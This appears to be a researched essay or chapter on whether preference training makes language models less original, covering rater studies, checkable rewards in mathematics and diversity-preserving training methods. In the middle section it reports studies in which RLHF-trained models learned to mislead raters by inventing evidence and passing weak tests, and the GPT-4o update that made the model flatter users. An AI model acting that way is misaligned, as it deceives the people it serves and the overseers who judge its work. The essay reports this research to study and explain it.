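The AI judge did badly on longer scholarly work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems, but a Qwen model used as a judge reversed the order. For overall usefulness, it gave the human reviews an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the usual chess formula, a gap that large means the lower-rated side almost never wins. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55) on whether a review covered the expected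 papers. It was much worse at telling good analysis from plausible mistakes, and a literature review's depth would be in its analysis.

AI judges don't reproduce popular taste either. Zhang and colleagues had four models rank real answers to the same question. The models picked the most popular of four answers between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Expert judgement may be easier to teach to a model than to get from a general-purpose one. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written texts paired with versions edited by professional writers, on the assumption that the edited version was better. These models outperformed GPT-4o at judging writing quality. Professional editors' preferences are therefore consistent enough for a model to learn from a modest amount of data, although a reward model can only learn what shows in the text.

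### Is accessibility a fault?

Many readers would say that a poem is better if they can understand it. Lasky, whose poems competed with ChatGPT's imitations, told the *Washington Post* that it was beautiful if people had a good experience with a poem, whoever wrote it. Even Davis, who thinks Whitman's poem is incomparably better than the imitation, accepts that preferring a cheery, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. For example, someone who wants four lines for a birthday card doesn't need a poem that takes a week of study to appreciate.

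Expert taste also changes over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of how American creative writing programmes moved from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. The experts in their study were writers aged 25 to 35 who all lived in the United States, and nearly all were enrolled in such programmes or had recently finished them. The experts agreed only moderately with one another about the prompted excerpts. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

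Experts may even be worse judges for some purposes because they have read so much. A comedian who has heard the mugging joke a hundred times will mark it down, but most wedding guests will be hearing it for the first time, so an ordinary rater is a better guide to how they will react.

This reply seems right about birthday cards and wedding jokes. It is a weaker defence of training one model for everybody on ordinary readers' votes, because people who want difficult writing are users too, and a majority vote can leave them with almost none of it. It also fails wherever the reader's enjoyment isn't the goal. Whether a research idea works or a program gives the right output doesn't depend on how much the rater liked reading it.

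### Research ideas on paper and in the lab

Research ideas provide a cleaner test because someone can carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either another expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas on paper before the work began and the projects after they were finished. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how the average scores changed.

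| Quality | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Judged on paper, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, not that they were worse. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four qualities, and these differences were statistically significant.

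The reviewers made this mistake even though they knew the field. Before the experiments, they could only guess at the results. Even the novelty scores for the AI ideas fell by about a point once reviewers saw the work, though novelty might seem possible to judge from the idea alone.

Part of the fall may come from how the AI ideas were chosen. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to find the best. Choosing the most impressive of thousands of proposals will favor some that sound better than they are, and those will disappoint when tried. The human experts had no such pool. Preference training carries a similar risk, because it also searches a huge number of possible outputs for those that score well. The study shows that experts misjudged AI ideas on paper, but it didn't compare models with and without preference training, so it doesn't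 show whether training on ratings made the ideas seem better than they were.

### Training on judgements that come too early

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues more directly tested the effect of training by comparing models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and the researchers checked these judgements against the known answers.

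People were more likely to believe the models' answers after RLHF, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers, for example by selecting or inventing supporting evidence. Some of their incorrect programs passed the simple tests people ran.

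This is stronger evidence for the criticism than any of the reader studies, because the same models became more persuasive without becoming more correct. The researchers used an ordinary RLHF procedure and weren't trying to train deceptive models. However, they tested only two tasks and deliberately limited the raters' time. Correctness is also only one part of depth. A convincing but wrong answer fails when an expert examines it, but the experiment doesn't show that RLHF makes a correct essay more superficial or a good story less original.

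Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in the shopping experiment described earlier, with ratings given before the customer knew how a purchase had turned out. They propose showing the rater a plausible outcome first, a method they call hindsight simulation. If an assistant says a television has a feature it lacks, the rater sees the customer discover this before giving a score.

They applied this to advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, using both reinforcement learning and DPO. In each setting, models trained with hindsight served users better than those trained on immediate ratings, and people who tried the assistants confirmed the improvement. They also argue mathematically that the method can help even if the model simulates the outcome, because the rater no longer has to rely on a prediction that the assistant's answer has influenced. The training ratings again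 came from language models, so the size of the effect with human raters is unknown.

#### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

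A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

OpenAI repeated the raters' mistake when it tested the model before release. The model did well in automatic evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Those testers, whose judgement was slower and harder to measure, had noticed a fault that quick ratings had missed and may have helped to cause.

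OpenAI didn't publish results for the same update without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. Agreeing with the user is also a different fault from writing something shallow or unoriginal, since an assistant can flatter someone in a complex and surprising essay.

#### Has training reduced originality?

Marco and colleagues cite a measurement that bears on originality, the Creativity Index from a 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues. The index estimates how much of a text could be pieced together from snippets already on the web, and a smaller share means a higher score. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and RLHF reduced the models' scores by about 30%.

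A drop of that size suggests that training makes models' wording less novel. But the index doesn't measure value, and a string of random words would score well. Some of the lost wording could therefore be awkward or meaningless phrases that readers wouldn't miss.

Researchers could test this by asking expert readers to compare stories from the same model before and after preference training. The readers would not know which version wrote each story, and they would have enough time to read each one twice. They would need several stories per prompt to notice repeated plots.

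## Do checkable rewards leave more room for original work?

Expert readers are scarce and often disagree about stories. In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument, so researchers can test a model's most unusual work without asking whether anyone likes it. They can therefore test a sweeping version of the criticism, that post-trained models can't produce anything deep or original. In late 2026, AI proved several theorems that mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades.

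### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator is a rule that moves the vectors in a space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one invariant line, and mathematicians use such lines to break operators into simpler pieces.

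The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Such a Hilbert space is the most direct infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space, with lengths and angles. An operator is bounded if it can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor.

Mathematicians had worked on this since the 1930s. Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace in the 1980s, but only in Banach spaces, which are more general and need not have angles. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, then withdrew it because it had a gap. Enflo argued in 2023 that the answer was yes.

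On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper showing that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. It constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, and its only author is Anthropic's model Claude. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation.

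The construction starts with nilpotent operators on finite-dimensional spaces. Applying a nilpotent operator enough times turns every vector into zero. These operators are extended to larger and larger spaces, and the final operator is the limit of the sequence. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that this limit has an invariant subspace.

Part of the idea came from a construction in an OpenAI result from the previous month, which Claude read on November 5 while working on the problem. That construction also built an operator out of blocks, but it separated them with projections that commute with the operator. The range of such a projection is always invariant, so no one could have answered the older question with that design. Claude's version instead links copies of the same block through small perturbations.

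The proof is original by the definition used so far, because nobody had made this change to the month-old construction it adapts. Human mathematicians adapt one another's constructions all the time. Someone with a stricter standard could still say that the proof shows no visible leap of creativity. El Comercio's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026) reported that verdict on an OpenAI model's solution to an equation dating from 1845. The proof is also deep, since most people couldn't tell from a quick reading whether it works.

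Other results from the same weeks support the same conclusion. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, a few hours apart, released proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. According to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced in November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained jointly with AI. The invariant subspace result is a cleaner test of what a model can do, because the paper credits the argument to the model alone.

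### What a proof checker accepts

Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include even the trivial steps that a proof written for people would skip. A human rater may mark an argument down because it is strange, or because well-known mathematicians have argued for the opposite conclusion. Neither affects Lean's check, which accepts a correct proof whether its method is standard or new. In the notation used earlier for typicality bias, the weight $\alpha$ on familiarity is zero.

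People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, Go Check Yourself (2026) therefore unpacked the definitions in Anthropic's files and confirmed that they describe a Hilbert space, not merely a Banach space. The auditors rebuilt the proof, and it passed three separate checkers. When they deleted "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, Lean rejected the proof.

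A checker doesn't favour new ideas either. When Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean accepted 30,300 theorems, including about 800 that were correct but turned out not to be needed. The invariant subspace proof is valuable because mathematicians had wanted the answer for decades, long before any program checked it. A test of correctness happens to test originality on a famous open problem, where any correct proof is new and worth having, but not on a textbook exercise.

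### Which reward deserves the credit?

The proof is a counterexample to the claim that post-trained models can't be deep or original, but it doesn't show that preference training is harmless. Without that training, the same model might have written more interesting stories or found the proof sooner.

It also doesn't show that checkable rewards produced the idea. Anthropic did not disclose exactly which model it used, as Antipov notes, and there is no public information about which rewards shaped it. The model's knowledge of operator theory presumably came from pretraining. Checking can also help after training, when a program discards failed attempts without changing the model. Human encouragement may matter too. In a note from August 2026 about an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical at first and reached the result "after some encouraging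 prompts". Failures mostly go unannounced, so outsiders can't tell how many problems the same model tried and failed to solve.

Researchers have compared smaller models before and after training with checkable rewards, and the results are less flattering.

### One attempt and many attempts

The usual score for a mathematics model is how often its first answer is right. Another score, called pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

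$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on six of them and reduces it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

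Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, to versions trained directly on checkable rewards. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them as attempts increased. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had already been through other post-training.

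In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new ones.

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, and they are even less likely in code, where a program has to pass every test.

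These results are compatible with the 93% of variety that Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept, because that figure measured how different the answers were, while pass@k measures how many problems a model can still solve. The two can move in opposite directions. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 and one other model removed most of Olmo 3's variety, but Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 could solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The small model gained methods that were new to it but that DeepSeek-R1 already used.

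### Why rare solutions disappear

A checkable reward can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces it during training. If the right idea comes up once in 1,000 attempts, sampling eight answers to a problem has a 0.8% chance of producing it, and sampling 32 raises the chance to only about 3%. When Yue and colleagues made the same increase, the trained model improved slightly but still eventually fell behind the base model.

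*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a reply from June 2026, accepts this diagnosis but not the idea that the base model sets a permanent limit. It points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability give it nothing to learn from, and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this. Its test is whether a trained model solves problems that its base model can't solve with the same large number of attempts, which is a fair way to tell whether training has extended what the model can do.

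When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. The penalty might have been expected to protect rare solutions, because the exact optimum described earlier keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. They tried only that one strength, so the result is weak evidence about penalties in general.

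Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, blame the direction of the penalty. The standard reverse KL penalty barely counts answers that the trained model has stopped giving. The forward version averages over the starting model's answers instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

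Suppose the starting model solves a problem with algebra 80% of the time and with a diagram 20% of the time, and training cuts the share of diagrams to 0.1%. The reverse divergence is then 0.22 and the forward divergence is 0.88. As the share of diagrams falls further toward zero, the reverse divergence stays at about 0.22, while the forward divergence grows without limit.

In tests on mathematics and on writing database queries, Li and colleagues found that forward penalties improved both first-attempt and many-attempt scores. The models also kept more of their skills on other tasks. So checkable rewards don't have to make a model lose its rarer solutions, although a penalty that preserves the starting model's methods can't by itself add new ones.

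The invariant subspace proof doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because pass@k counts separate attempts at a fixed question, whereas Claude received new material while it worked. It read the OpenAI construction nine days before it had a proof. Yue and colleagues also suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new kinds of reasoning. Nobody has published how often the base version of Anthropic's model would find the same argument.

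### Work that no program can check

Generating many attempts is useful only if there is a way to pick out the good one. The proof checker Lean can check 128 proofs overnight, but a person has to read 128 jokes about coffee to find the best. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

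Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents wrote two research papers and the researchers who wrote the original human papers reviewed them. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Neither reviewer found a novel contribution. One, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a step Lean would have rejected at once. The other, David Africa, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", which resembles the cautious phrasing that raters may favor when they judge one response at a time.

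Two papers are too few to establish a wide gap, and the reviewers may have been too harsh on work that competed with their own. The study also doesn't show that preference training caused the failures. Open-ended research is longer and messier than a benchmark problem, and the agents may have had little training in choosing what to investigate. Still, the agents failed mostly through poor judgement, which a checkable reward doesn't measure.

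Philosophy could borrow part of the mathematicians' method by using software to check whether arguments are valid. Lean can confirm that if causing needless suffering is wrong, and factory farming causes needless suffering, then factory farming is wrong. But people who reject that conclusion almost always dispute the premises or the meaning of "needless" rather than the inference, and Lean can't settle those disputes. A checker could usefully catch invalid arguments that read well, but a model rewarded only for validity could produce many valid inferences from dull assumptions.

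For fiction, a program can count syllables, flag copied sentences and perhaps notice when a dead character reappears. A terrible story can pass all of these tests, and a great writer might break some of the rules on purpose. Whether people finish a novel, or return to it years later, is closer to what matters, but it still depends on readers' judgment and takes longer to measure.

Strategic work at least has outcomes that can be checked. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. Publication is a real test that the developer doesn't control, but it doesn't show that anybody wanted the app. The paper also warns that app stores should expect spam from agents. For business plans or diplomacy, the result may take years and depend heavily on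 luck. Distinguishing a plan that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time would take nearly 400 trials of each, and most strategies are tried only once. A simulation can supply the trials, but the model then learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in the real world.

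## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Remedies can test the explanations given so far if developers change one part of the process at a time. If a change restores variety, the part they changed probably mattered. OpenAI changed the reward and the training data together when it treated ChatGPT's goblins, so that remedy isn't such a test.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy to apply changes only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after its method, in which the user adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the request for a coffee joke. In the paper's example, the model replies with a pun on "latte love" (probability 0.18), a latte in therapy (0.15), a line about espresso being "a good shot" (0.12), the "depresso" joke (0.10) and the cold-brew joke (0.07). The user or a program then picks one at random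 or in proportion to the stated probabilities. Someone who wants rarer jokes can ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the threshold increased diversity.

The method relies on a model's most likely response changing with the prompt. A collapsed model gives its most likely joke when a user asks for one, but when the user asks for five, the most likely response is a list of five different jokes. The paper argues that also asking for each joke's probability brings the list closer to the spread of jokes the base model learned in pretraining.

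The researchers compared prompts, allowing each one 30 responses per topic. The table gives embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over several commercial and open models.

| Prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The full method multiplied diversity by 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain list alone produced 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

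People also rated how much the two responses in a pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Average ratings rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The paper's headline figure, a 25.7% improvement in human ratings, is close to the gain for poems alone, while the gains were about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes. These ratings measure difference, so they don't show that people found the responses better or more original.

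*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking models for probabilities along with their answers. In one test, models listed up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked only to list them all and 87% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

The probabilities a model states may not match how often it would give each answer if asked repeatedly for just one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this point in its title. One of its test prompts tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asks it to correct the imbalance. Having a program instead of the model draw at random from a list avoids the problem.

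The method needs no training, but someone who wants one joke has to generate five. It can also lower quality. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini wrote worse when asked for lists, with or without probabilities, while the quality of larger models' writing fell less. Larger models improved when the prompt told them to reason first or when the request was spread over several turns. Asking for too many responses at once also lowered quality. The paper reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

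Some of the added variety was useful for training, because a model learns more from a varied set of exercises, even if no single exercise is original. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned small models on them. Qwen3-4B answered 40.7% of test problems correctly before this training. Its score fell to 34.5% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 42.1% with questions from lists and 45.5% with questions from lists with probabilities.

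### Is the variety still in the model?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning that a fix requires changing how the model is trained. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that prompting recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity. The two studies changed different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

In the test described earlier, Karouzos and colleagues only switched off the Think models' reasoning. The models still gave one answer to each request, so the test can't rule out that other changes to the prompt, such as asking for a list, would make the answers more varied. Training can make a model's single answers alike while leaving it able to produce other answers when asked for several.

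This ability doesn't help people who ask an ordinary question. A thousand users who each ask for one coffee joke will still get the mugging joke unless they, or the product's developer, change the prompt.

*Verbalized Sampling* presents its prompting method as a consequence of typicality bias, but the method also increased diversity in a model that had been through SFT but no preference training. It would probably work whatever had narrowed the model's usual answers, so its success doesn't show what caused the collapse.

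### Changing the objective

Two methods keep the reward model and change what training does with its scores. The first, preference matching, aims to reproduce the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the negative logarithm of the model's own probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

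This is equivalent to using an entropy bonus with no reference model. The solution is the earlier one with $\beta$ set to 1 and every response equally likely at the start, so the model produces responses in the same proportions as raters prefer them.

The reward still reflects the raters' taste, but training no longer exaggerates it. Under the assumptions of the earlier table of four equally good jokes, typicality bias now raises the reference probabilities to the power $\alpha$, or 0.57, rather than the 6.7 of standard training with a $\beta$ of 0.1. The rarest joke then makes up about 15% of the outputs, up from 0.008%.

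Dropping the reference model creates a practical problem because most possible strings of text are nonsense, and the formula gives each of them some probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with their method for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This supports their claim that the KL penalty distorts preferences, at least in these two small, old models.

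The method makes the model less reliable on questions with one correct answer, because the model also reproduces raters' mistakes. It guarantees only that the model follows the reward model, so it adds originality only if raters already reward originality.

The second method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), tries to make all good answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues choose one good answer $z$ that is common under the reference model and use it as an anchor. They then adjust the reward of every other answer $y$ that counts as good:

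$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

This meets the earlier condition for equal probability, so every good answer ends up as likely as the anchor. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a fresh joke that is initially 100 times less likely than the anchor gets a reward 0.46 higher than the anchor's. Answers that don't count as good keep their original rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues report greater diversity without a loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. This is good evidence that the standard objective causes some of the collapse, because they changed only the reward. But MARA relies heavily on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model wrongly accepts a bad joke as good, that joke gets the same probability as the best one. The formula also counts each wording separately, so a joke with a thousand phrasings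 can still appear far more often than a joke with one. And training can't reward a rare answer that the model never produces.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing an answer's reward by its current probability, which in theory makes the model give each answer in proportion to its reward. An answer worth 0.5 would appear half as often as an answer worth 1. It would appear about 148 times less often under the standard objective, with equal starting probabilities and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The new rule preserves variety, but it gives mediocre answers a large share of the output.

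### Choosing rare but good responses

Developers can also keep the usual objective and change the preference pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, describe a method called DivPO that does this. For the coffee prompt, it would work as follows:

1. The model writes many jokes, and a reward model scores them.
2. The jokes with scores near the top form one group, and those near the bottom form another.
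3. The rarest joke in the top group becomes the chosen response.
4. The most common joke in the bottom group becomes the rejected response.
5. Ordinary DPO trains the model on the pair.

Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, unusual words or an AI judge's opinion. The setting $\rho$ controls how far below the best score a joke can fall and still join the top group. A higher $\rho$ gives more variety but accepts weaker jokes.

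In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated 10,000 fictional people, each with a first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. More than a tenth of them were named Astrid. The table shows the results after the researchers trained the model on pairs drawn from its own latest outputs.

| Model | Distinct values as a share of valid outputs | Outputs in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before further training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
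| After DPO | 8.5% | over 99.9% |
| After DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 1.2% | 100% |

The abstract gives DivPO's advantage over DPO as 45.6%, which is the difference in percentage points. DivPO's score was more than six times DPO's, with about the same quality according to a reward model.

The DPO result also shows that variety can fall without raters favoring familiar names. Its training pairs contrasted correctly formatted outputs with incorrectly formatted ones, and training for the format alone removed almost two-thirds of the variety.

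DivPO's results for fiction are more modest than its headline figures. Lanchantin and colleagues report 74.6% more diversity than DPO with a 6.4% drop in quality, but this was for lists of five words that might appear in a story. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times, while DivPO's lists contained 58 different words. When the original Llama model turned such lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's lists had about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and scored about 2% lower. A reward model judged quality, so the study shows that the outputs differed more from each other, not that they were more original.

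#### Giving unusual winners more weight

Another approach keeps every pair but lets some count for more. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the training loss becomes

$$-\,w(y_c)\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Ordinary DPO sets the weight $w$ to 1. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) sets it to the chosen story's average distance from other stories written for the same prompt, so a winning story twice as unusual as another gets twice the weight. An unusual story that loses the vote gets no extra weight, so the method can only partly offset raters' preference for the familiar.

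Midjourney's method for widening the range of LLMs' creative writing used stories posted on Reddit, with upvotes as the measure of quality. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method increased diversity by 23% and lowered the quality score by 5%. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The modified Llama model also wrote about bear princes and an underwater kingdom.

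Chung and colleagues report that their best model wrote stories as varied as the human ones and about as good as GPT-4o's, and a human evaluation supported their claims about diversity and quality. Quality dropped when there were too few stories per prompt, though a small change to the objective or better training stories fixed this. The method therefore needs several good responses to each prompt, which are more expensive to collect than a single pair. Upvotes measure popularity with online readers, so a high quality score may still reflect immediate appeal.

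*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewarding originality. Its weight is a sum of scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and developers can adjust the importance of each. Surprise is the response's perplexity under another model, so the method directly favours winning responses that are unpredictable. The training pairs came from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to psychological creativity tests, with human ratings of how creative the responses were.

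Even ordinary DPO on these pairs produced more novel, varied and surprising responses than GPT-4o and other existing assistants. This suggests that preference training can increase variety when raters are asked to reward creativity. But the models had also learned from human answers during SFT, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

People then compared the models' responses for creativity without knowing that AI had written them. The version trained with rewards for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four comparison models. Adding the quality score made it slightly less successful. The test used only one task, completing sentences, and its 320 comparisons covered 20 pairings of models, about 16 each. It measured what seemed creative on a short reading, which may differ from what experts would find original.

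Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that this method made their models more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. Their data included answers to tests of malevolent creativity, which may be part of the reason. They did not measure the size of the increase.

#### Later methods

Several later methods give developers finer control:

- *Diverse, not Short* (2025) controlled the length of responses when selecting pairs, so that training wouldn't gain variety by changing length. With only 3,000 pairs, it increased diversity on four creative tasks, and quality either rose or fell slightly.
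- Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score groups of responses for quality and for differences in meaning. A reward for the whole group can penalise repetition that a score for each response separately would miss.
- Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, teach a model to insert markers that switch it into writing more like a base model's. People rated its stories as more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers found no loss of quality. Using this model as the starting point for reinforcement learning also improved mathematics scores by about 4% on one test and 5 points on another.
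- *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to link different kinds of answer to different control tokens, so that a user can request another kind directly.
- *PRISM* (2026), which has no connection with the dataset of the same name, also makes variety something a user can control. It reports that this preserves a wider range of solutions during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

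Of these results, Sahu and colleagues' is the best evidence of originality, because people judged creativity and the baseline was the ordinary post-trained model. But readers can call a story creative because it surprises them once, without checking whether anyone has told it before.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* gives a reason to doubt many of the reported gains. It found that stories became more uniform in how their mood changes over time and in the kind of opening they have, even when models were trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to training that amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. A model could therefore learn to vary its characters, settings and vocabulary while giving every story a similar shape, and word counts or embeddings might not reveal this.

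None of these changes to preference pairs addresses variety lost in SFT. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example answers from more than one or two teacher models, but they did not test this in a training experiment. They also suspect that broader data would slow the loss without raising the final level of variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, training the base model on more creative writing before reinforcement learning. This additional pretraining leaves a model that can't follow instructions, so the researchers restore that ability by adding to its weights the difference between the original assistant's weights and the original base model's.

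### Changing who rates

Expert raters are an obvious remedy if ordinary raters miss depth, but they are expensive. The trained writers who compared literary excerpts in the study described earlier earned $7.50 per comparison. At that rate, a million preference pairs, about as many as Tülu 3 used, would cost $7.5 million. By Lambert's estimates, ordinary raters would cost at least $1 million and an AI judge less than $10,000.

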